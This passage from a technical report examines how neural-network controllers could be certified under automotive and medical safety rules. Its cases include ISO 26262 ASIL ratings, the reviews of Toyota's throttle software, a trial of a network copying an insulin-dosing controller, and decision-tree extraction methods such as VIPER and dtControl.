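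No developer tests hand-written level A code for three billion hours either, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. People trust that code partly because they can reason about inputs that nobody tested. A reviewer who reads `range_ft < 2000` knows that the condition is true at 1,750 feet, but testing a network at 1,500 and 1,999 feet does not show what it will do in between.

Where a controller has only a few inputs, a mathematical proof or a check of every rounded input can supply that missing knowledge without anyone reading the network. This is the strongest case for replacing inspection, and Christensen and colleagues rely on it to argue that safety nets meet several of EASA's objectives. A camera-based system has too many inputs for this, and nobody has formally defined which images contain a runway sign. Its developer would have to rely on statistics, redundant networks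 and monitors, each of which leaves a failure rate that is difficult to estimate at level A. EASA's initial limit on criticality lets the agency gather experience with less critical systems first.

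## Neural networks under the car standard ISO 26262

The carmaker, its suppliers and assessors independent of the developers judge whether a neural network satisfies ISO 26262. No regulator approves most car software the way EASA approves each aircraft design. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and examine the safety concept for its electronic brakes and steering, but they do not certify the software against ISO 26262.

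### Rating a braking function

Each of the three factors behind an ASIL has its own scale:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injury | Severe injury, survival probable | Fatal injury, or survival uncertain | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1–10% of driving time | Over 10% of driving time |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm | 90–99% can | Fewer than 90% can | – |

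The standard's table of combinations is equivalent to adding up the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary good development is enough. This report's table shows the sum for an automatic emergency brake, with illustrative ratings.

| Failure | S | E | C | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a clear motorway, with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
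| The same false alarm, but the system can brake only briefly and gently | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| No braking in an emergency, with an attentive driver | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |

A missed emergency gets a lower rating than a false alarm because emergencies are rare and the driver can still brake. An ASIL is lower when drivers are expected to be able to avoid the harm, so overestimating their ability can lower the rating, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots lowered the hazard rating of MCAS.

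### Which methods work on a network

DO-178C lists objectives, while Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, mostly lists methods and says how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the methods for handling errors from the 2011 edition:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
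| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended" and "o" means no recommendation either way. A developer may use a different method but must explain why it meets the same requirement. The tables also include measures of structural coverage, and MC/DC is highly recommended at ASIL D.

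Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods in Part 6. They assessed the 34 that apply to individual software units, assuming that engineers would still write the program connecting the units.

| Verdict for a learned component | Example |
|---|---|
| Works unchanged | Testing at the boundaries of the input range |
| Works if adapted | Walking through the design with reviewers |
| Does not apply | Using each variable name for only one purpose |

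About 40% of the 34 unit methods (13 or 14) did not apply to neural networks at all. Many of the others do apply because they test a component only from the outside. Fault injection also applies, because an engineer can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. But the highly recommended methods that worked unchanged were mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the methods fit neural networks least well at the higher ASILs, where the standard is strictest.

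These counts describe the standard's first edition, which a second edition replaced in 2018. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, adapted each for networks trained on labelled examples, and proposed new requirements where it found gaps.

Two of the 2017 recommendations by Salay and colleagues are still relevant to the choice between a network and readable code. They proposed that the standard could require conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and relax the requirement for a complete specification only for tasks such as recognising pedestrians. Under that rule, a network that copies a complete table, as the ACAS Xu networks do, would be hard to justify. They also wanted the standard to discourage "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because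 these have no stable parts that an assessor can examine separately.

Their definitions favour generated transparent controllers, because a component counts as "programmed" if its final form is in a programming language, whether a person or a tool wrote it. All 34 unit methods would then be available for a generated program, but it would also have to respect the standard's limits on component size, which a decision tree with millions of nodes would exceed.

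### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions. But a car can also cause harm when its camera, computer and code all work as designed. For example, a camera-based emergency brake might misclassify the shadow of a bridge as a lorry and brake hard on an empty road. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". The developer looks for limits in the sensors, algorithms or specification, and for the "triggering conditions" that make those limits dangerous, such as a low sun behind a bridge.

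ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The 172-page document concentrates on machine learning. According to ISO, its scope includes inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware errors.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still governs the vehicle function around it, including ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs. The vehicle's safety requirements pass down to the model. If the model cannot meet them, perhaps because suitable data is scarce, the developer has to revise the requirements or the design around the model.

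*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the emphasis moves from the implementation to the data and tools, as it does in EASA's learning assurance. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component, but no agreed method exists for doing this in cars that drive themselves part of the time.

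A hypothetical target shows why it is difficult to convert a failure rate per hour into an error rate per image. Suppose the car may make one false emergency stop in 100 million hours, and its network processes ten images a second, or 3.6 trillion images in that time. If one wrong image is enough to trigger the brakes, the network may make one such error in 3.6 trillion images. If braking requires three wrong images in a row, the network may make one error in about 15,000 images, provided the errors are independent. They are not, because a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. The permissible error rate therefore lies between these figures and depends on how the errors cluster on real roads.

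ISO/PAS 8800 also gives no specific guidance on development tools that use AI, so it offers little help with a language model that writes automotive code. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models running inside the vehicle, where a slow answer can itself be a hazard.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* reported plans to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data. UL expected publication in 2027, but Omnex, a training company, expects it in the second quarter of 2028, with a second draft due at the end of 2026 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). A project to write a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular vehicle functions began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive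 use cases*.

### Pairing a network with a conventional channel

A rule called ASIL decomposition can spare a developer from having to bring a network up to ASIL D. It lets two elements share a safety requirement, and each may then carry a lower ASIL. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM (ordinary quality management). In the last case, a conventional channel can meet the full ASIL D requirement while the network needs only QM. Tests of the combined system must still meet ASIL D.

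Each element must be able to fulfil the shared requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. The developer has to show that no single cause can make both fail and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other.

For the emergency brake, the shared requirement might be "never brake hard without an obstacle". A neural network processes camera images and requests braking. A short conventional program reads the radar data and allows hard braking only if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. An object 30 metres ahead, closing at 25 metres per second, is 1.2 seconds away, so the program allows braking. If the network requests hard braking for the bridge's shadow, the radar detects no object and the program blocks the request.

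This argument fails if the program gets its distances from the same camera as the network, since the shadow could cause errors in both. It also fails if both run on one processor and the network's software can overwrite the program's memory.

Even with full independence, a program that can only block braking doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian. A missed emergency was rated ASIL A above, so the network itself would have to meet ASIL A. In a car without an attentive driver, the system must do all the braking and nobody can step in, which could raise that rating to D. The conventional channel would then have to detect pedestrians and start braking by itself, but developers use networks for this task because they can't fully specify it.

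### A network that estimates battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, applied this kind of architecture to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The network doesn't choose control actions, but the battery management system relies on its estimate. If the estimate is too low, charging may continue for too long, and in the worst case the battery overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment.

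The network is recurrent, meaning it processes a sequence of measurements. It reads 300 successive values of voltage, current and temperature and returns an estimate as a percentage. A simpler monitor without AI uses voltage and temperature to block the estimate when there is a danger of overheating. Engineers can develop and test the monitor under ISO 26262 and assess the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

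The assurance claimed for this design is limited because the monitor catches only some of the ways the estimate can go wrong. For the rest, safety still depends partly on the network, so someone has to show how the network behaves when a sensor gets stuck, drifts or goes out of range.

Skoglund and colleagues tested part of this by fixing single bits of the inputs at 0 or 1. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1, and some of the bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. Fixing the eleventh bit at 1 leaves 0.75 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. Because the voltage falls as the battery empties, this fault caused large errors below about 44% charge but had no effect on a fuller battery, so a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

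A range check would catch 1.6, because no valid input exceeds 1, but it would miss a high exponent bit stuck at 0, which turns 0.75 into a number close to zero that is still within the range. The size of the input error was also a poor guide to that of the output error. With bits stuck at 0, temperature had the largest input errors but the smallest effect on the estimate.

The results show that the network needs protection from bad inputs, but not that this monitor provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues left tests of the monitor for future work. The monitor uses two of the network's three kinds of input. If both read the same voltage sensor, a single fault could produce a wrong estimate and keep the monitor from detecting the danger. The independence condition is meant to prevent this. The network was a research model trained on public data from six discharge cycles, not part of a production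 car.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle code

A conventional program can also be hard to judge, as two reviews of Toyota's electronic throttle software showed. Drivers had reported cars accelerating by themselves, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. The engineers found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration, but added that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

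The team had the source code, several analysis tools and daily meetings with Toyota's engineers, but only about four months. NASA's software appendix describes what made the work slow:

| Feature of the code | What NASA found |
|---|---|
| Variables open to every part of the program | 9,273, which would take 17 to 34 weeks to check by hand |
| Different names for the same thing | As many as 1,002 for one item |
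| Long functions | 200 above 75 lines, the longest with 740 |
| Functions that call each other in a loop | Present in three places, some of which NASA left unanalysed |

Each line was legal C that a programmer could read, but its effect could depend on code elsewhere in the program. Suppose one line is `throttle = target`, and any of the program's 24 tasks (parts that take turns on the processor) can change `target`. To know what the line will do, a reviewer has to find every place that writes to `target`, perhaps under another name, and work out the order in which the tasks run. Toyota told NASA that its engineers had checked access to the shared variables by hand. NASA inspected a small random sample and found no discrepancies.

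The plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, relied on a longer review. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he led seven engineers hired on behalf of people suing the company. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the team spent about 18 months with the code. The team also read the code for a second chip that monitors the main processor, code that Barr says NASA never received.

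Barr's central finding concerned "Task X", which turned the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle command. If a corrupted bit in the operating system's records stopped this task, another task would keep applying the last command, and the pedal would have no effect. Most of the fail-safes could not help because they were part of Task X too. In a vehicle test of this failure, a car cruising at 68 mph accelerated to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

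Barr also found a possible source of such corruption. The program had 4,096 bytes for its stack, the working memory that functions use while they run, and an overflow could overwrite other data. Toyota had told NASA that the program would use at most 41% of the stack. Even without counting the functions that call each other in a loop, Barr put the maximum at 94%, which left about 250 bytes. Toyota's calculation had omitted about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack.

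In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for the crash. Barr had testified that the crash more likely than not happened because Task X stopped running. He conceded that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine objected that an expert can show jurors real bugs without credibly linking them to the accident. The magazine disclosed that the author's company had since worked for several carmakers.

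The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. NASA looked for a demonstrated cause of the reported events and did not evaluate Toyota's process for managing hazards. Barr asked whether the design could contain a fault, and a civil court only had to find that a cause was probable. The vehicle test shows that the car could accelerate once Task X had stopped, but not how often the task stops on the road or whether it stopped before this crash.

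Experts also drew different conclusions from the same code. One of NASA's tools produced 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines. NASA regards a figure near or below one as a sign of well-managed development. Philip Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the number of shared variables alone made the software unsafe, saying "I don't need to see all 10,000" (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). Both can be right, because NASA measured the density of suspicious lines, while Koopman objected to how many parts of the program a reviewer must understand at once.

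A reviewer must be able to work out what one part of a generated controller does without tracing thousands of connections to the rest. Writing the controller in a readable language does not guarantee this. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, six years after the 2005 Camry's model year, recommends methods that help, including small components, few shared variables and no functions that call themselves. A tool can check a generated program for all three before anyone reads it.

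## Insulin dosing: a control algorithm re-encoded as a network

Medical regulators can ask for a trial in which people use the controller and researchers measure what happens to them. Aircraft and car makers rarely have such evidence. In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a trial of this kind for a neural network that controls insulin dosing. They had trained the network to copy a conventional dosing algorithm, much as the ACAS Xu networks copy a table.

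### The dosing loop and its two hazards

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, consists of a glucose sensor, an algorithm that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them. The algorithm adjusts the dose as new sensor readings show the effect of earlier doses, typically every 5 to 10 minutes according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. The approved systems described in *Closed-loop therapy* are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter information about meals.

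Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which in severe cases leads to seizures and loss of consciousness. Too little causes high blood glucose, which can develop into diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. MobiHealthNews reported that the FDA warned of both when it authorised the first controller of this type.

Too much insulin is harder to correct than too little. If a dose is too small, the algorithm can add more at the next step. But a pump can't remove insulin, and current systems have no drug that raises glucose, as Reenberg points out in a thesis on the artificial pancreas. After an overdose, the system can only stop the pump and sound an alarm.

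### One dosing step in numbers

A simple controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. But sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, and insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, so a purely reactive controller responds late. *Diabetes Technology* gives this as one reason researchers came to prefer model-predictive control, in which the algorithm uses a model of the body to predict the effect of each possible dose and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

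Suppose a person's glucose is 160 mg/dL and rising, and the target is 120 (all numbers here are invented). The model predicts that each extra unit of insulin will lower glucose by 10 mg/dL after one hour, 30 after two and 40 after three. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its distance from the target, multiplied by ten if the prediction is below the target.

| Extra insulin | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Total penalty |
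|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 190 | 200 | 180 | 14,900 |
| 1 unit | 180 | 170 | 140 | 6,500 |
| 2 units | 170 | 140 | 100 | 6,900 |
| 3 units | 160 | 110 | 60 | 38,600 |

The controller chooses 1 unit. Without the factor of ten, the penalty for 2 units would fall to 3,300, and the controller would choose 2 units instead. A reviewer can check this with a calculator and ask who chose the factor and why.

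A real controller compares whole series of small doses, delivers only the first dose of the best series, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. There are too many possible series to list, so the program uses a numerical solver, which improves a candidate series step by step. This takes a lot of computation for a small device.

### A network trained to copy the controller

*MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing that calculation with a network trained on the controller's decisions. During training, the controller had full information about the patient's state, while the network learned to choose doses from measurements alone.

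The Virginia team applied the same general idea to its own model-predictive controller. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that the training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days of the controller's operation.

Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes then used both algorithms, in random order, in a supervised hotel. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, specifies an 18-hour experiment with each algorithm and the same meals and activities both times. The trial was open label, so participants and staff could know which algorithm was in use. Rodrigues and colleagues give the results:

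| Measure | Network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range (70–180 mg/dL) | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Time to compute a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

The difference in time in range is about 13 minutes in an 18-hour session, and it shrinks by almost half after a statistical adjustment. No serious adverse events occurred with either algorithm.

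These results are encouraging but cannot rule out rare failures. No serious events occurred in 15 sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as 18% of sessions at 95% confidence. The trial excluded anyone who had recently had ketoacidosis or severe low blood sugar, and all participants already used an automated system. According to the registry entry, the trial was too small to formally test whether the network was as good as the original algorithm.

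The team also ran both algorithms on the same inputs. The recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour, which is very little. But a small average doesn't rule out a dangerous error. The average would be the same if 999 of every 1,000 recommendations were identical and the other was wrong by 31 units per hour.

The case for replacing the original controller is also weaker than the sixfold speedup suggests. The University of Virginia's *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (2024) presents the speedup as a way to run the algorithm on devices with little computing power, such as a pump. But on a processor a thousand times slower, the original would still finish in 8.3 seconds, well before the next dose is due. The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, already runs its algorithm on the pump, according to an FDA clearance letter (2025).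 The network could still save memory and battery power, and it removes the solver, whose running time can vary from one dose to the next.

### Safeguards around the network

According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the Virginia team acknowledged the problem of "black-box" decisions and called for rigorous training, external safety supervision and regulatory oversight. An external supervisor can be a short, readable program, like a run-time monitor in an aircraft. For example, it could block insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and cap every dose.

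In a trial of PEPPER, a system that recommends mealtime insulin, such safety limits constrained a median of 5% of the recommendations. In another trial, the network supervised a model-predictive controller, suspending its insulin delivery when the network predicted low glucose. Because that network can only stop insulin, its mistakes can cause high glucose but not an overdose, as long as the main controller doses correctly. Suspension software can also be a separate product. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers predictive low-glucose software from Medtronic that works with a compatible pump.

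A developer can also test whether a network's outputs are consistent with basic physiology. Kushner trained networks on data from 24 people to predict glucose an hour ahead, then checked whether more insulin always lowered the prediction. All the networks were about equally accurate, but only the one with that rule built into its structure fully satisfied it. The others could have learned to associate insulin with rising glucose, because people take insulin when their glucose is about to rise. A network that copies a controller learns doses instead of predictions, but a developer could similarly test that a higher glucose reading never reduces the dose when the other inputs stay the same.

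### Comparison with the ACAS Xu networks

Like the ACAS Xu developers, the Virginia team had a reference to copy, so it could produce as much training and test data as it wanted. But the two references allow different kinds of checks.

| | ACAS Xu networks | Insulin network |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A finite table of scores | A program that calculates doses |
| Main reason for the copy | Less memory | Less computing |
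| Output | Scores for five advisories | An amount of insulin |
| Can a program check every reference answer? | Yes | Not in practice |
| Evidence from operation | Simulated encounters | Simulation and a trial with 15 people |

A dosing algorithm has to consider past readings as well as the present one. An hour of readings at five-minute intervals, each rounded to one of 20 levels, has about 4 quadrillion possible combinations. Checking a million per second would take 130 years, even without counting previous doses, meals and personal settings. A safety net like the one for HorizontalCAS is therefore impractical unless the developer drastically reduces the inputs.

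A tiny error in the insulin network's output changes the dose only slightly, and the controller can partly correct it after the next reading. In ACAS Xu, a tiny error can change "strong left" to "strong right" when the two scores are nearly equal. Average agreement is therefore more informative for insulin dosing than for collision avoidance, provided the developer also reports the largest differences.

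As with the ACAS Xu table, a perfect copy also reproduces any mistake in the original, such as too much insulin after exercise.

### Smaller networks and learned doses

The Virginia group followed the hotel trial with a smaller network for a system called AIDANET. The network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. That 99% figure is more informative than an average, but it doesn't show how large the differences were in the remaining 1% of doses, which is about three doses a day at one dose every five minutes.

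*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a trial in which six adults used AIDANET for a week in their daily lives. On most days they did not announce meals.

| | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Time below 70 mg/dL rose from about 1.5 to 2.7 hours a week, although it stayed within acceptable limits and no serious adverse events occurred. The trial compared the whole system with each person's usual treatment, so the results do not separate the effect of the network from that of the new dosing strategy.

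The group's next project uses reinforcement learning, without a reference controller, to decide on extra insulin. University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a three-week trial with 16 adults comparing AIDANET with and without this feature. The "FDA approval" it mentions appears to be permission to run the trial, not to sell the system. CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* listed the trial as recruiting in May 2025. Developers can't measure how close this feature's doses are to the right ones, so most of the evidence has to come from simulated and clinical outcomes.

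None of the Virginia networks appears to have clearance for sale.

### What reviewers require

Under IEC 62304, an insulin controller falls into class C, the strictest, unless safeguards outside it reduce the risk enough. Class C requires a detailed design and extra checks for each software unit, but not MC/DC or any other measure of structural coverage. A developer could document a network's layers and weights, and a reviewer could confirm that the code matches them. That would satisfy part of the standard without explaining why the network outputs a particular dose.

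The FDA has specific rules for insulin controllers that work with separately approved sensors and pumps. Its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts them in the agency's middle risk class and lists the requirements for that type of device, called "special controls". The agency created the category in 2019 for Tandem's Control-IQ and later cleared the Omnipod 5 and Medtronic software under the same regulation.

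| Risk | Evidence the FDA requires |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate dosing | Clinical data, software validation, user training and drug information |
| Hidden software flaws | Thorough software testing and proof that the safeguards work |
| Lost connection to the sensor or pump | Tests showing that treatment stays safe |
| Failure to find the cause of a malfunction | Tests of the device's event log |

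None of these controls requires readable logic. The developer must provide a traceability analysis that links each hazard to the safeguard that controls it and to the test of that safeguard, whereas DO-178C also requires a link to each piece of code. Even for finding the cause of a malfunction, the required evidence is a log of at least the commands, alarms, malfunctions and connection problems. To replay a network's decision, an investigator would also need the glucose readings and other inputs, which the log does not have to include.

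*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* asserts that safety logic must be auditable and traceable for approval. The special controls support this for the safeguards but not for every calculation inside the controller, so a network constrained by readable limits could comply.

New controllers normally reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The developer of a network that closely copies a cleared algorithm can reasonably argue that it meets this requirement, but an FDA reviewer could decide that the network's opacity raises a new question.

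The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding advice on devices that adjust treatment automatically. It recommends that developers consider differences between patients, changes within one patient, sensor errors and users who trust the automation too much. It lists "lack of operational transparency" as a possible hazard, but gives no specific recommendations for machine learning. Developers who use machine learning should discuss their design and test plan with the agency before they apply.

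A developer who expects to retrain a network can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on safety. Once the FDA authorises it, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A reference controller makes the plan easier to write, because the developer can limit how far the new network's doses may differ from the reference controller's. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The guidance covers the product's whole life, including its data, testing and monitoring after release. The draft is open to revision and does not bind developers.

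The European Union's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment. The Act's requirements for such AI do not yet apply in 2026, and the European Commission has proposed moving them into the medical device rules.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

US law favours readable reasoning in one kind of medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must give recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals from a diagnostic device. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, without having to rely primarily on the program.

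A program might suggest a starting dose of 16 units a day and show that it multiplied the patient's weight, 80 kilograms, by 0.2 units per kilogram. A doctor can check the formula and prescribe less if the patient has kidney disease. A readable formula matters here because the doctor's judgment is the safeguard against an unsuitable dose.

An automatic doser fails this test even if its code is clear. It processes a stream of sensor readings, its user is usually a patient, and it commands the pump instead of making a recommendation. If it doses every five minutes, a clinician would have to review 288 decisions a day, including those made while the patient sleeps. A readable controller therefore needs FDA clearance, as a neural one does.

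Doctors who can review a recommendation also won't necessarily review it carefully. In a Chinese hospital trial described by Rodrigues and colleagues, doctors adopted 98.9% of an AI system's insulin recommendations. Glucose control was no worse than when senior specialists chose the doses, so the doctors may have been right to agree. But the acceptance rate doesn't show how often they would have caught a bad recommendation.

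### Clinical evidence in place of inspection

The case for relying on trials is stronger for insulin than for most control software. People respond differently to the same dose, and each person's response changes with illness, exercise and time of day. Reading a controller's equations can't show whether its model fits the people who use it, so even a fully readable controller needs clinical data.

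Trials can also detect smaller risks than the Virginia study could, since it observed each algorithm for a total of only 270 hours, or about 11 days. To show with 95% confidence that a type of failure happens less than once in 100 years of use, a developer would need about 300 person-years without one. Six hundred people could provide that in six months, whereas the equivalent test for a catastrophic aircraft failure would take three billion flight hours. Severe low blood sugar is harder to study because it also happens with conventional treatment, so researchers have to compare groups instead of waiting for a single event. The FDA can require developers to collect data after release to look for rare harms.

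A trial's results apply directly only to the version and the people tested. A developer who copies an established controller as a network can cite the original's larger trials and years of use, then show that the network gives nearly the same doses. Most of the argument then depends on that comparison, so the developer needs to report the largest differences and when they occurred. Readable limits can rule out clearly dangerous doses. But whether 1 unit or 2 is better for a person at 160 mg/dL depends on how that person's body responds, and clinical data are better evidence of that than the controller's code.

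## How readable controllers are generated, and how well they perform

Developers can generate a readable controller by copying a trained network or a table into a decision tree, by searching through combinations of simple building blocks, or by having a language model write a program and revise it after testing it in simulation. The best results are a few lines long and control a simulated machine as well as a network does. On harder tasks, the readable version often performs worse or grows too large to read.

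### Copying a network into a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a trained network's choices. The network must already perform well. It must also supply a score for each action, which is the total reward it expects after taking that action. VIPER works in rounds:

1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action.
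2. VIPER fits a tree to these records, giving more weight to states where a mistake is costly.
3. The tree takes over control. For each state it reaches, VIPER records the action the network would have taken and adds this to the earlier records.
4. VIPER repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The third step is needed because a tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visits, so records of the network's own runs would contain no examples of how to recover.

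A state's weight is the score of its best action minus the score of its worst. The following scores are invented for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. When the pole is nearly upright, pushing left scores 200 and pushing right scores 199, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, the scores are 180 and 5, so the weight is 175 and the tree-fitting step samples that state 175 times as often. In the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the smallest tree that played perfectly from 7,967 nodes to 769.

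| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In the first three tasks, both controllers reached the maximum score. The cart-pole tree is a single test with two possible actions. The half-cheetah tree kept 96% of the network's score but has nearly 10,000 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the tests that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but can't work through the tree unaided to predict what it will do. Such trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not give the best trade-off between size and performance.

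A controller can also score perfectly and still have a fault. Bastani and colleagues used a proof tool to find a starting position from which the simplified Pong tree would lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. The team found the part of the tree responsible, added one test at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each proof took less than five seconds.

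The cart-pole proof was narrower, covering only the first ten time steps and using a simplified model of the motion. Both the tree and the network kept the pole from falling but did not bring it to rest, so neither was stable in the engineering sense. To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a controller designed with classical control theory instead.

### Copying a table of safe actions

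Some design tools compute a table of safe actions from a model of the machine, with a proof that the machine stays within a safe range if it follows the table. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that turns such tables into trees and keeps the guarantee. The tool looks for the test that best separates states with different actions, splits the table there and repeats the process on each part until all the states in a part share an action. Unlike VIPER, which estimates a tree from samples, dtControl goes through the whole table, so its tree gives an allowed action for every entry.

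The trees become much smaller when the table allows several actions in the same state. Suppose one state allows braking or coasting, another only braking, and a third braking or accelerating. An exact tree, which keeps every allowed action, has to separate the three states, but a tree that needs only one safe action per state can use "brake" for all of them. The node counts below include tests and final actions.

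| Controller | States in the table | Nodes in the exact tree | Nodes with one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 195 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 43,195 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 913,857 | – |

The small heating tree works like two thermostats. One heater runs when the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the other runs when the fifth room is at or below the same temperature. A reader can see from the tree that the building needs temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms, which would be hard to notice in a table of 26,244 rows.

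Reading a small cruise-control tree revealed that it slowed the car down when the car in front was far away. Ashok and colleagues traced this to an error in the model the tool had used to compute the table. The proof had held for the faulty model, so only a reader who knew how cars should behave could spot the problem.

Searching for the smallest safe controller can also produce one that performs badly. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) report in *dtControl 2.0* that the three-node cruise-control tree only ever slows the car to its minimum speed, so the car never hits the one in front but does not keep up with traffic. They then used the equations of motion to derive tests that combine speeds and distance in one formula. Because an engineer supplied this physics, a tree with only 11 nodes could keep every safe action in the original table, and so lost no performance.

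### Trees for the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu has only seven inputs, all of them meaningful, yet no readable version of its table has closely matched the original. Julian and colleagues first tried the simplest kind of formula, a weighted sum of the inputs. Its typical error was 17.9, about the same as the spread of the scores, so it did hardly better than always guessing the average score. The decision trees described earlier were still wrong in more than 6% of states.

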